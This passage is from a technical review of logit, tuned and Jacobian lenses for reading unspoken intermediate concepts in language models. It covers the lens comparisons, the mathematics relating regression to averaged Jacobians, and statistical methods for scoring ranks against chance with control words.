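Another refinement, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each and combines the eight averages with fitted weights. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the weights are chosen to bring out the hidden step on a set of practice questions, such as "heart" when a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The J++-lens also changes how derivatives pass through the network, to reduce noise. The refinement improves the readouts but weakens one advantage of the standard Jacobian lens, which has never been trained to show hidden steps,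 so its training can't be the reason one appears.

### The three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on the six prompt sets and scored each by pass@k across a range of k. The Jacobian lens did best on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the multihop and association sets and substantial on the multilingual, order-of-operations, poetry and typo sets. The tuned lens came last, and on association and poetry, where the next token at the reading position is uninformative, it recovered almost nothing.

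The layer-by-layer readouts show how the other two lenses fail. On the earlier question with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", the logit lens found both words in the same upper layers as the Jacobian lens. Below layer 58, where the Jacobian lens showed "color", the logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". (Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage depth, from 0 to 100.) The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared in its list at some layers, but ranked below words that the model might say next.

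Other prompts gave similar results. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but only the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers. The lenses differed most when the model read the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein or a face drawn in punctuation marks. For these inputs, the Jacobian lens gave a coherent series of concepts, while the logit lens gave mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the logit lens's failures, so the prompts are weak evidence of how often it fails, and the six sets are better evidence.

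The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens was the worst, behind even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage. That is fair for a test of unspoken steps, but a lens that ranked words at random would also predict badly, so the case for the Jacobian lens rests on its finding the right hidden words.

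The Jacobian lens has only a modest lead on the multihop set, so in a spider-type test the logit lens, which needs no fitting, would find most of the same concepts. The scoring may also hide some of the difference between the lenses. A concept counts as found if it reaches the top ranks at any layer, so a lens that finds "Mars" only at layer 70 gets as much credit as one that finds it at layer 45. Nanda makes this point in the Jacobian lens's favour, noting that intermediate concepts are often still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well.

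Concepts also appear earlier with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens in a small open model. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial, tested Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" ranked among the top eight words only after layer 26, and "eight" followed at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" overtook it. The words appeared in the order a person would expect, though this is only one prompt.

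Nanda's team repeated the comparison on Qwen 3.6 27B, using new questions suited to that model, and had mixed results. The results replicated on the multilingual and typo sets. Nanda also counts the association set as a success despite its low scores, because the new questions accepted only one correct word. The results did not replicate on the poetry and arithmetic sets, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. An attempted replication on GPT-2 found the Jacobian lens no better than the logit lens.

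### Where in the model the readouts make sense

All of these lenses are unreliable in a model's early layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives coherent readouts from about layer 38 to about layer 92. Gurnee and colleagues inferred this range from several measurements that changed at roughly the same depths. One was how sharply the scores peak on a few words, which was at the level of random noise for the first third of the model. Another was how often the top word stays the same from one position to the next, which rose at the start of the range, as expected if the readout reflects a passage's topic more than its individual words.

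Within that range, the Jacobian lens finds hidden concepts from layer 38 to 58 that the logit lens mostly misses, and the two lenses gradually come to agree from layer 62 to 92. In the last few layers, all three lenses show the model's next token and usually no longer show a hidden concept. A test that reads only the last layers will therefore usually miss the concept with any lens, and one that reads only the first third will get noise.

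The noise might mean that the early layers contain no concepts of this kind, or that they contain them in a form the lens can't read. To get evidence that didn't depend on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", replaced the input vector for a country with a blend of two countries' vectors, and varied the proportions. In early layers the hidden state followed the blend smoothly. From around layer 38 it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This shows that something in the model changes at that depth, but not that the earlier layers hold no readable concepts.

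Researchers should check the range before using it on another model. Nanda's team found similar blocks of layers in Qwen 3.6 27B, but their boundaries were less distinct.

The sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" gives an example of a good readout inside the range. In Claude Opus 4.5, the number 21 reached the top of the ranking around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and then 49. Gurnee and colleagues read all three at the last token of the prompt, so the order can't come from differences in token position.

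This is stronger evidence than a single hidden word would be, because the sum fixes the order in advance. Reading the prompt might bring up 21 or 42 as a by-product, but there would be no reason to expect them in the order of the calculation. The lens also can't have learned the order from sums, since it's a fixed matrix at each layer, averaged over general text.

The gap between the two is approximate. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 layers, so eight points on their scale is about two samples, and Nanda notes that the steps may look sharper than they are. But Nanda also points to a check that doesn't use the lens, in which vectors for the three numbers, made by averaging hidden states and taking differences, gave the same bands of layers.

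### Why a regression and an averaged derivative can differ

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace the later layers with a single matrix. They show different words partly because the tuned lens fits a line to data, while the Jacobian lens averages slopes.

Yan and colleagues worked out when the two coincide. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the final states at the present and later positions, treated as a function of the hidden state $h$. A least-squares regression finds the matrix $W^*$ and constant that predict $f(h)$ from $h$ with the smallest average squared error. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the hidden states, the matrix is

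$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

The average Jacobian is $\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]$. If $p$ is the probability density of hidden states, integration by parts turns this average of slopes into an average of the function itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,\nabla \log p(h)^\top\big].$$

For a Gaussian distribution, $\nabla \log p(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this gives $\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)^\top]\,\Sigma^{-1}$, which is $W^*$. So if hidden states were Gaussian, the Jacobian lens would use the slope of the best linear prediction of future final states, however non-linear the later layers were. This is a case of Stein's lemma (1981), which Gurnee and colleagues use to motivate a related readout for words of several tokens.

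Real models depart from this ideal in two ways, which Yan and colleagues call biases. First, $f$ is non-linear, so even the best linear fit misses its curvature. Second, hidden states aren't Gaussian. If $r(h)$ is the difference between the true $\nabla \log p(h)$ and its Gaussian form, and $\tilde f$ is $f$ minus its mean, then the regression matrix and the average Jacobian differ by the average of $\tilde f(h)\,r(h)^\top$.

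In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. Yan and colleagues take this to explain why the Jacobian lens fails in early layers, where one matrix is too crude a substitute for the many layers still to come. If they are right, noise in the first third of a model comes from the lens and is little evidence of what the states contain.

Nanda's explanation seems at first to contradict this one. Nanda thinks the Jacobian lens works better than the tuned lens because it is *not* a regression. When a model represents basketball in a middle layer, the later layers compute related things, and a regression learns to predict those too. A derivative measures the effect of strengthening the concept by an infinitesimal amount, which is too small to trigger that further computation. The Jacobian lens's output is therefore closer to the content of the state itself.

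An invented example with one number shows how both can be right. Let $x$ be the strength of "spider" in a hidden state, and suppose it is 0 in 90 per cent of texts and 2 in the rest. The later layers add $x$ to the score for the word "spider" and $x^2$ to the score for "8". The squared term represents a computation that has little effect until the concept is strong.

| Word | Effect of $x$ on its score | Regression slope | Average derivative |
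|---|---|---|---|
| spider | $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | $x^2$ | 2 | 0.4 |

The regression line for "8" passes through 0 at $x = 0$ and 4 at $x = 2$, so its slope is 2. The derivative of $x^2$ is $2x$, which is 0 in 90 per cent of texts and 4 in 10 per cent, so it averages 0.4. A lens built from the regression ranks "8" above "spider", and one built from the derivative reverses that order. If $x$ followed a Gaussian distribution with the same mean of 0.2, both methods would give 0.4 for "8", as the theorem requires.

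The gap between the two arises when a concept is usually absent and occasionally strong. This is realistic for "spider", since most texts have nothing to do with spiders. What Yan and colleagues count as an error in the lens may therefore help reveal hidden steps.

Context is another reason the derivative and the regression differ, and it would apply even if every state were Gaussian. The final state depends on the hidden states at many positions, which are correlated. A derivative with respect to one state holds the others fixed, while a regression on that state also picks up the others' contributions to the extent that they vary with it. Yan and colleagues leave this effect out of their mathematics by treating the final states as a function of one hidden state.

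In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the Gaussian account because hidden states have a few coordinates with values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. To determine which directions survive the averaging, they show that the length of $J_\ell v$, for a unit vector $v$, is the product of three factors: how large an effect $v$ has on the final states, how steady that effect is across later positions, and how similar it is across texts. In four open models, the leading directions of the Jacobian lens scored higher on all three factors than random directions.

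This account also implies that the lens will miss some information. A concept's effect will partly cancel in the average if it depends heavily on context, as in the two-dimensional example where the axes changed places in only half the texts. Information that matters for one word and then changes, such as a part of speech, will also partly cancel. The lens should be better at detecting a topic like "spider".

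There is also direct evidence that the derivative contains information a regression couldn't supply. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) treats a layer's hidden states as lying on a curved surface within the full space. Real states vary along the surface, so a regression learns mainly from that variation. A derivative also measures the response to changes that would push a state off the surface. Much of the lens's power came from directions at right angles to the surface, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that directions along the surface would account for most of the signal. This is slightly uncomfortable because the lens then depends on how the model responds to states it may never produce.

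None of this proves that the derivative alone explains the results on Sonnet 4.5, because the tuned lens also has a different target. It is trained to match next-token probabilities, whereas the Jacobian lens describes effects on the final states at the current and later positions. To tell how much of the tuned lens's failure comes from regression and how much from its target, we would need to compare it with a least-squares regression onto those same final states, which might skip to the answer less often.

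### Finding the answer in the first layers

A tuned lens can find the model's prediction in very early layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often the lens ranked first the token the model finally predicted. At layer 1 it did so at about 20 per cent of positions by one of their figures and 28 to 33 per cent by another. In the long middle stretch of layers, the rate rose to about 56 per cent. The logit lens's rate was about 1 per cent in the early layers and 3 to 10 per cent in the middle ones, and it reached 30 to 50 per cent only in the last fifth of the model.

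They used ordinary tuned lenses and simplified them by keeping only the strongest directions of each matrix $A_\ell$. The same group had earlier trained a low-rank affine lens, whose matrix can act on only a few directions, and found that 3 to 10 per cent of the state's dimensions were enough to match the full lens. The information that predicts the next token therefore seems to occupy a small part of the hidden state. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the early layers produce several candidates at once and that most of the remaining layers narrow them down, though they note that their evidence is correlational.

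The study measured access to the final token, which on the spider prompt is "8". A lens with a perfect score on that measure would show "8" at every layer and never show "spider". So the finding that a lens works from layer 1 doesn't mean it would solve the spider test's problem of unreadable early layers.

The early successes probably also come from easy cases, since many tokens in ordinary text can be predicted from the one before, such as the second half of a split word. After one layer, the state at "is" still mostly encodes "is", and the model has had only that layer in which to combine webs with legs. If "8" ranked well at that point, it would most likely be because the lens had learned which words tend to follow such a phrase.

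Gurnee and colleagues found a particularly clear case of this in Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, and without it the two lenses gave nearly the same output. The constant is identical for every prompt, so it can make common words more likely but holds no information about the question. The lenses for Qwen and OLMo may behave differently, but anyone who reports a word from a tuned lens at an early layer should first check whether the constant put it there.

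### Purpose and cost

The logit lens needs no fitting, so there is no training data to bias its results. It captures much of what the Jacobian lens does in the model's later layers, and Gurnee and colleagues call it quite useful in practice. It is a sensible first step for a question like the spider one. If "spider" appears in its ranking, a more elaborate readout is mostly unnecessary. If it doesn't, the result means little until one also tries a lens that can read the middle layers.

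The tuned lens is the right choice for finding the depth at which someone can predict the model's output from its hidden state. It takes more training than the other two lenses. Lombardo and colleagues used a collection of 226 million tokens, and training on two graphics processors took from a few hours for the smallest models to about four days for the largest. Gurnee and colleagues say that, for finding unspoken steps, it has given them nothing that the other two lenses didn't.

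The Jacobian lens has the best evidence behind it for the spider test, and it can be fitted with less compute than its default of 1,000 texts would take. Fitting it requires backward passes, which compute derivatives from the output back towards the input. Each pass gives one row of every layer's matrix, so each text needs as many passes as the hidden state has coordinates. The largest GPT-2 would need 1,600 passes per text, or 1.6 million for the default 1,000 texts. But on Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on 10 texts already beat both other lenses, and more texts brought only modest gains. Nanda's team fitted a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four texts in about an hour on eight processors, though they didn't check that lens thoroughly.

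Many users don't need to fit a lens themselves. The *Jacobian Lens* repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has ready-made lenses for open models, and the Gemma example used one of them. Only people with access to a closed model's weights can use any of the three lenses on it.

A Jacobian lens you fit yourself needs careful checking, because a faulty one can give plausible results. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four fitting mistakes that all did so. One was using the state entering a layer instead of the state leaving it. This produced a lens for the neighbouring layer, so similar to the correct one that the difference looked like noise, and only comparison with a published lens revealed the mistake.

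The lens's settings can also matter. The lens that Gurnee and colleagues used for Sonnet 4.5 measures effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added stray words to the readout. The public code skips the first 16 positions of each text, where hidden states are unusual because later positions attend to them heavily. In *J Lens*, the GPT-2 replication, changing the number of skipped positions improved the median rank in early layers by up to 20 times.

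Even a correctly fitted lens makes characteristic errors. When Petrowitsch and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to look for hidden behaviours in altered models, it often ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers. A word that appears for almost any prompt is not evidence of what the model represents for a particular prompt, however high it ranks. The experimenter should also choose the lens, its settings and the range of layers before looking at the test questions, because trying three lenses and reporting whichever one finds "spider" makes a chance result more likely.

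## Scoring ranks and ruling out chance

A rank of 4 for "spider" out of 100,000 tokens means little until we know how high an irrelevant word would rank in the same test.

### From ranks to a single number

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports pass@k, the share of known intermediate concepts that reach the top k ranks in at least one of the layers read. Only a concept's best rank across those layers therefore matters. If a test covers four concepts whose best ranks are 1, 4, 30 and 2,000, pass@10 is 50%, because two of the four reach the top 10.

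| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 of 4 concepts | 0.25 |
| pass@10 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| pass@100 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | (1 + 1/4 + 1/30 + 1/2,000) / 4 | 0.32 |
| Harmonic mean rank | 1 / mean reciprocal rank | 3.1 |
| Ordinary mean rank | (1 + 4 + 30 + 2,000) / 4 | 509 |

The ordinary mean is nearly useless here because the one failure, at rank 2,000, determines it. The mean reciprocal rank instead depends almost entirely on the best results. Improving the concept at rank 4 to rank 1 would raise it by 0.19, but improving the one at rank 2,000 to rank 30 would raise it by less than 0.01. The harmonic mean rank is the reciprocal of the mean reciprocal rank, so it has the same weakness. Its value of 3.1 suggests that the concepts typically came third, although half of them ranked 30th or worse.

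Any single pass@k depends on the choice of k, so Gurnee and colleagues plot pass@k against the logarithm of k and measure the area under the curve. They scale the area so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If k runs from 1 to K, the area is

$$A = \frac{1}{\log K}\int_1^K \text{pass@}k \; d(\log k).$$

A concept with best rank $r$ starts to count at $k = r$, so it contributes $1 - \log r / \log K$, or nothing if $r$ is larger than $K$. With K = 1,000, the four concepts contribute 1, 0.80, 0.51 and 0, and the area is their average, 0.58. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold improvement in rank counts the same from 10 to 1 as from 1,000 to 100. The area also depends on K. The same four ranks give 0.49 with K = 100 and 0.73 with K = 100,000, so areas from two studies are comparable only if both used the same K.

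Some researchers score probability instead of rank, as Yang and colleagues did with "Stevie". Rank depends only on the order of the scores, while probability also depends on the gaps between them. In the five-word toy model, the second-ranked word had a probability of 17 per cent at layer 2 and 6 per cent at layer 3. In a real vocabulary, the scores in a middle layer may be so close together that the top-ranked word has a probability well below 1 per cent. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the ranking unchanged but move most of the probability to the top few words. Probability therefore partly reflects how large the lens's scores are at a given layer, so ranks are safer for comparing layers or lenses. However, a rank of 1 doesn't show whether the word scored far above the next one or only slightly above it.

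### What searching does

Let the vocabulary have V tokens and count a success whenever a token reaches the top k. A token whose rank is random succeeds in one cell, meaning one layer at one position, with probability k/V. Over n independent cells, it succeeds at least once with probability

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{V}\right)^n.$$

For a list of words, n is roughly the number of words multiplied by the number of cells. With 100,000 tokens and a top-ten criterion, the chance of a false success grows quickly:

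| Search | Draws | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word, 1 layer, 1 position | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 word, 25 layers, 1 position | 25 | 0.25% |
| 50 words, 25 layers, 1 position | 1,250 | 12% |
| 1 word, 25 layers, 100 positions | 2,500 | 22% |
| 50 words, 25 layers, 100 positions | 125,000 | over 99.99% |

The second row is close to what Gurnee and colleagues did with their six prompt sets, choosing one position per prompt. The last row describes someone who scrolls through a long transcript looking for any word on a list of suspicious ones, and who is practically guaranteed to find one. Even for the short spider prompt in the largest GPT-2, with its smaller vocabulary and 528 hidden states, a random token has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in at least one top ten.

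Searching more cells also improves the best rank that chance alone would produce. A random token's best rank over n cells averages about V/(n + 1), which is roughly 3,800 for 25 cells (one position) and 40 for 2,500 cells (100 positions). The best rank of 2,000 in the example above is therefore no evidence, even if the experimenter read only one position. A best rank of 30 is good evidence if the experimenter read one position, because a random token would match it less than 1 per cent of the time, but over 100 positions a random token would match it more often than not.

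These figures assume that a random token is equally likely to have any rank and that each cell is an independent draw, but real readouts violate both assumptions. A hidden state changes only gradually from one layer to the next, so a token that ranks badly at layer 20 will probably rank badly at layer 21. Twenty-five layers therefore give fewer than 25 separate chances, and the true rate of false successes is lower than the formula gives. For the same reason, a word that stays at the top for eight neighbouring layers hasn't passed eight independent tests.

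Some words rank high more often than others because they are common or related to the prompt's topic, which raises the rate of false successes, often substantially. If such a word reaches the top ten in 1 per cent of cells, a hundred times the uniform rate, it will do so in at least one of 25 independent layers 22 per cent of the time. The formula can show how easily a search produces false successes, but the actual rate has to be measured.

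Gurnee and colleagues tested for chance in experiments that asked a model to hold a concept in mind, such as citrus fruit, while copying an unrelated sentence. They counted a trial as a success if the concept reached rank 1 at any layer and any position, a criterion that could easily be met by luck. But when they ran the prompts without the instruction, the success rate was about zero, which rules out luck in the search as an explanation. In another control, the prompt mentioned the concept without giving any instruction about it. The concept still reached rank 1 on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised the success rate only a little. Most of the effect therefore came from naming the concept, which the baseline without an instruction could not have shown.

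The number of questions also limits precision. The multihop set has 50 hidden concepts, so if a lens found half of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 37 to 63 per cent. A modest difference between two lenses could easily be noise, although comparing them question by question is more precise than comparing their totals.

### Why common words rank high

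Part of a word's score can be the same for every prompt. GPT-2's final normalization ends by adding a learned constant vector $c$. If $u$ is the state before that addition and $w$ is a token's row of the unembedding, the token's score is

$$w \cdot (u + c) = w \cdot u + w \cdot c.$$

The second term is constant for each token, whatever the prompt, layer or lens. In GPT-2 small, its correlation with the log of the token's frequency in text is 0.656, so it mostly raises common tokens. Many newer models have no such constant, but any component their hidden states share across prompts has the same effect. Common words benefit because, in training, a model with no information about the context does best by predicting words like "the".

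Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, measured this effect in early layers by running tuned lenses for four open models on Wikipedia passages and grouping each layer's top-ranked token by how common it was. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first more than 75 per cent of the time, although these tokens make up only about 33 per cent of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80 per cent of these early top-ranked tokens.

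With the logit lens, by contrast, most of the top words in early layers came from outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode those layers. Tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top thousand, so a nearly random choice will usually be one of them. An experimenter therefore can't assume that frequency distorts every lens in the same way.

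Gupta and colleagues interpret the common words as the model's first guesses, which later layers refine. The words could also come from the tuned lens itself, which they checked in two ways. First, they found that each token's average probability in early layers matched its average at the output. This is weak evidence, because a lens that always gave the model's average output, whatever the prompt, would match as well. Second, they retrained the lens after reducing the influence of "the" on its training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top-ranked word in early layers, which is harder to attribute to the lens. Under either explanation, a common word at the top of an early layer provides very little information about the prompt, so the choice between them hardly matters for a test of hidden concepts.

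Words can also rank high for reasons other than frequency. Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens, which can read words of several tokens by comparing a hidden state with average states from passages that lead up to each word. With this lens, a small set of words ranked near the top on a large share of transcripts where they had no apparent relevance. Removing these words from the vocabulary worked well, though Gurnee and colleagues concede that it isn't a principled solution. It also means the lens will miss one of these words on the rare occasion when it is the right answer.

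### The comparison on GPT-2

A replication attempt on GPT-2, which found no advantage for the Jacobian lens, shows how much common words can distort a score. It recorded the rank that each lens gave to the token GPT-2 finally predicted, on 60 prompts not used to fit the lens. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens had the better (lower) median rank at all 11 layers tested. The Jacobian lens's median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and improved to between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did better at only one of 23 layers, with a median rank of 220 against 221. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference.

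Subtracting the constant term from both lenses worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, close to the bottom of the vocabulary. Much of what had looked like early prediction of the next word came from this term, which favours common tokens. Because the term had helped both lenses, the Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

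A lens can get a good median rank by ranking filler highly on every prompt, because the next token in ordinary text is often a comma or another common token. The replication found this with a variant of the Jacobian lens, which it made by setting all but the largest 1 per cent of the entries in the lens's matrix to zero. The variant beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it had stopped responding to the prompts. Across all 60, only nine different tokens ever came first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries were concentrated in two coordinates known to have abnormally large values in GPT-2. Anyone who reports a median rank should also report how many different tokens came first.

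This comparison tested how well each lens recovers the next token, which the Jacobian lens isn't built to do, as its poor results on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed. The replication also scored tokens one to five places further ahead, which is closer to the lens's purpose, and the Jacobian lens did worse there too. In GPT-2 medium, its disadvantage grew from about 5 units of log probability at the nearest of these positions to more than 7 at the furthest. This is evidence against the lens being generally good at predicting later words in small models. But predicting the exact word at a given position is a different task from finding an unspoken concept, and none of the prompts tested for one. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether either lens could find "spider" in GPT-2, if GPT-2 represents it at all.

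### Words of the right kind

A word can also rise because it belongs to the type of word the prompt calls for. Gupta and colleagues gave their models multiple-choice questions with the options A, B, C and D, and reviews to label "positive" or "negative". In the first half of the layers, all the valid options rose towards the top of the ranking together. The later layers determined which one became the answer, and until then the order partly reflected a fixed bias. On the reviews, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

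They confirmed the two stages without a lens by taking the hidden state from a review and inserting it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but in a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative", which didn't fit the question. The layer where the answer switched matched the tuned lens's readout in three of the four models. It didn't match in Llama 3 8B, partly because the readout for reviews included "neutral", which wasn't one of the options.

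The same could happen with the spider question. The words "the animal that" might raise the ranks of "spider", "ant" and "crab" together before the model has worked out which animal spins webs. A rank of 20 for "spider" would then show only that the model expects an animal. To show that the model represents the spider in particular, "spider" has to rank better than other animals on the same prompt.

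Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, use a comparison of this kind. They apply the logit lens just before a multiple-choice answer and rank only the four option letters against each other, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. The chance level is then known exactly, since a random ranking puts the correct letter first 25 per cent of the time. They tested four models on four datasets, with 100 questions from each, and found that accuracy jumped at one particular layer. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the results were:

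| Model | Layer of the jump | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

They defined the layer as the one where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improved most. Even in noise, the largest of several dozen changes would be a jump of some size. The finding is convincing because each model tended to show the same layer on different data. The largest improvement came at the model's usual layer in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and both exceptions involved the hardest dataset. Further training on the datasets didn't change the layer, except in one of those exceptions, where it moved back to the usual one.

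Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe accuracy before the jump as close to chance. That is fair for Qwen and Llama, but with 100 questions, Mistral's 45 per cent is well above what guessing would produce. Chance accuracy also doesn't prove that the model is undecided. The logit lens may be unable to read those layers, or the answer may be there in a form that the study didn't count, such as "b" or "second", as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge. The results also varied with the labels used. With Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy reached only 57 per cent after the jump and rose to 77 per cent at the output, whereas with ordinary numerals almost all of the rise came at the jump.

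Ranking a word only against its alternatives suits the spider test because it removes any advantage that all animal words share. It does not remove the advantages of individual words. If a model gives "A" or "spider" an advantage on every question, that word will win its comparison too often, so each alternative has to be the right answer equally often. The method also discards each word's position in the full vocabulary. If "spider" comes 40,000th and "ant" 60,000th, the state distinguishes the two animals, but neither word would appear near the top of the list.

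### Subtracting the average state

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) applied a Jacobian lens to vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and found that some words rank high on any input. These models turn an image into a series of vectors and process them alongside the question's tokens, so the lens can rank the same vocabulary at image and text positions. When averaging the Jacobians, they gave image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight so that the many image positions would not dominate.

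Their first experiment used 100 questions with one-word answers and read the last position before the answer, at layer 32 of Qwen3-VL-8B. The model saw the right image, a blank image with a sentence naming the answer, both the right image and the sentence, or a blank image with no sentence. Most studies of text models lack a control like the last condition. The image and the sentence each made the answer more likely to rank near the top. On a question about a skateboarding move, "grind" ranked first with any of this evidence, but it still ranked ninth with none. A top-ten criterion would have counted that as a success even though the model had only the question.

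At the image positions, the problem was worse. Huang and Wang averaged the hidden states over all of an image's positions, and for almost every image the top words included "photo" and "image". These are accurate, but they carry no information about what the image shows. Huang and Wang's remedy was to average the same kind of state over a collection of ordinary photographs and subtract the result, $\mu$, before applying the lens. Apart from the final normalization, a word's score becomes

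$$w \cdot J_\ell(h - \mu) = w \cdot J_\ell h \; - \; w \cdot J_\ell\,\mu,$$

which is its score on this image minus its score on the average image. Suppose "photo" scores 9 on a picture of a bicycle and 9 on the average image, while "bicycle" scores 4 and 1. Without the subtraction "photo" wins by 9 to 4, and with it "bicycle" wins by 3 to 0.

On 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object, subtracting the reference raised the share with the object's name in the top ten from 0.8 to 69.5 per cent. But when Huang and Wang instead read each position separately and gave each word its highest score at any position, the subtraction lowered the share from 6.3 to 1.6 per cent. The readout just before the answer already worked well without the subtraction.

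The same correction would suit text prompts. For the spider question, the reference could be the average state at "is" over many questions of the form "The number of legs on the animal that ... is". Subtracting it would remove whatever "legs" and "animal" contribute to every such prompt. The result depends on which questions are included, because a set mostly about spiders would also remove the spider concept. After correction, a high rank means that the model represents a word more strongly than usual, which can be true even of a word it is very unlikely to say.

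Huang and Wang also examined the layer at which a concept appears before the answer. They showed the model 100 scenes of three objects and asked three questions about each scene, each pointing to a different object without naming it. A scene passed at a given layer only if the requested object outranked the other two for all three questions. A scene therefore fails if one object always ranks first because it is large or has a common name, and random rankings would pass only one time in 27. The pass rate was near zero in the early layers and rose sharply in a later band, before the layers that prepare the output. Because the wording of a question can suggest the object, Huang and Wang repeated the questions with a plain grey image, and the rise was much smaller.

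They call the later band the model's workspace, a name taken from the range of layers where Gurnee and colleagues got coherent readouts. They set its boundaries by hand, partly from the readout curves, so those curves can't confirm that the boundaries are right, as they point out. This circularity is weakest for the Qwen models, where the start of the band came largely from changes in the geometry of the lens vectors. For the Gemma models, they relied more on the readouts. The rise with depth and the contrast with the grey image don't depend on where the boundaries are.

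In another of their examples, the model described a picture of a kite, a cat and a suitcase. "Suitcase" ranked well in the later band while the model was still writing "green" and "vintage", and it also ranked well in earlier layers once it was in the text. If a supposedly hidden concept is readable in unusually early layers, that is a reason to check whether the word, or a closely related one, is already in the prompt.

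### A baseline procedure

The experimenter fixes the threshold, lens, layers and position before scoring the test questions. If the right position is unclear, naming two or three candidates in advance is better than searching the whole prompt, because every control can then go through the same small search.

Researchers also need to list the accepted words beforehand, including synonyms, other spellings and translations. When Huang and Wang showed their model a Canadian flag and asked which country it represented, "Canada" with a leading space came first. The same word without the space came second, the Chinese name third and "canada" fourth, with two forms of "Canadian" seventh and eighth. If the Chinese name had come first, a test that accepted only the English one would have given the concept a worse rank. A strongly represented concept can also push one of its forms down the ranking by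 raising the others above it.

Every extra form raises the chance of a false success. In the uniform calculation, using seven forms instead of one raises it from 0.25 to about 1.7 per cent over 25 layers, so a control concept should have as many forms as the target. It is best to leave out fragments such as "can", because they begin many other words. Adding words after seeing the readout is worse than having a long list. Huang and Wang's second method picks the words that best reconstruct a concept's hidden states, and for Canada these included "maple", at rank 116, and "bc", at rank 7,376. This is a reasonable way to describe a state, but counting those words as successes on the same states would not be a fair test, because they were chosen to fit those states.

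Next come the control concepts, which should match the target in category and frequency. For "spider" these might be "crab", "beetle" and "snail", provided the model's vocabulary has a single token for each. The experimenter finds each control's best rank on the spider prompt over the same layers and positions. With m controls, the target's chance level is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that rank at least as well}}{1 + m}.$$

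If "spider" ranks above all 19 controls, p is 1/20, or 5 per cent. With 99 controls, it could be as low as 1 per cent. The controls are subject to the same bias and the same search, so the calculation doesn't require uniform ranks or independent layers. It assumes that "spider" would be no more likely than the controls to rank well if there were no particular reason for the model to represent a spider. A control that is much rarer than "spider", or that belongs to another category, breaks that assumption and makes the test too easy to pass.

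Some words have advantages that no matching can remove. Exchanging the labels between questions deals with those, because each word then serves as its own control. Suppose the test has three questions about the number of legs on an animal, and the best ranks are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| The animal in the question | "spider" | "bee" | "crab" |
|---|---|---|---|
| spins webs | **2** | 310 | 95 |
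| makes honey | 140 | **5** | 1,200 |
| walks sideways | 60 | 900 | **8** |

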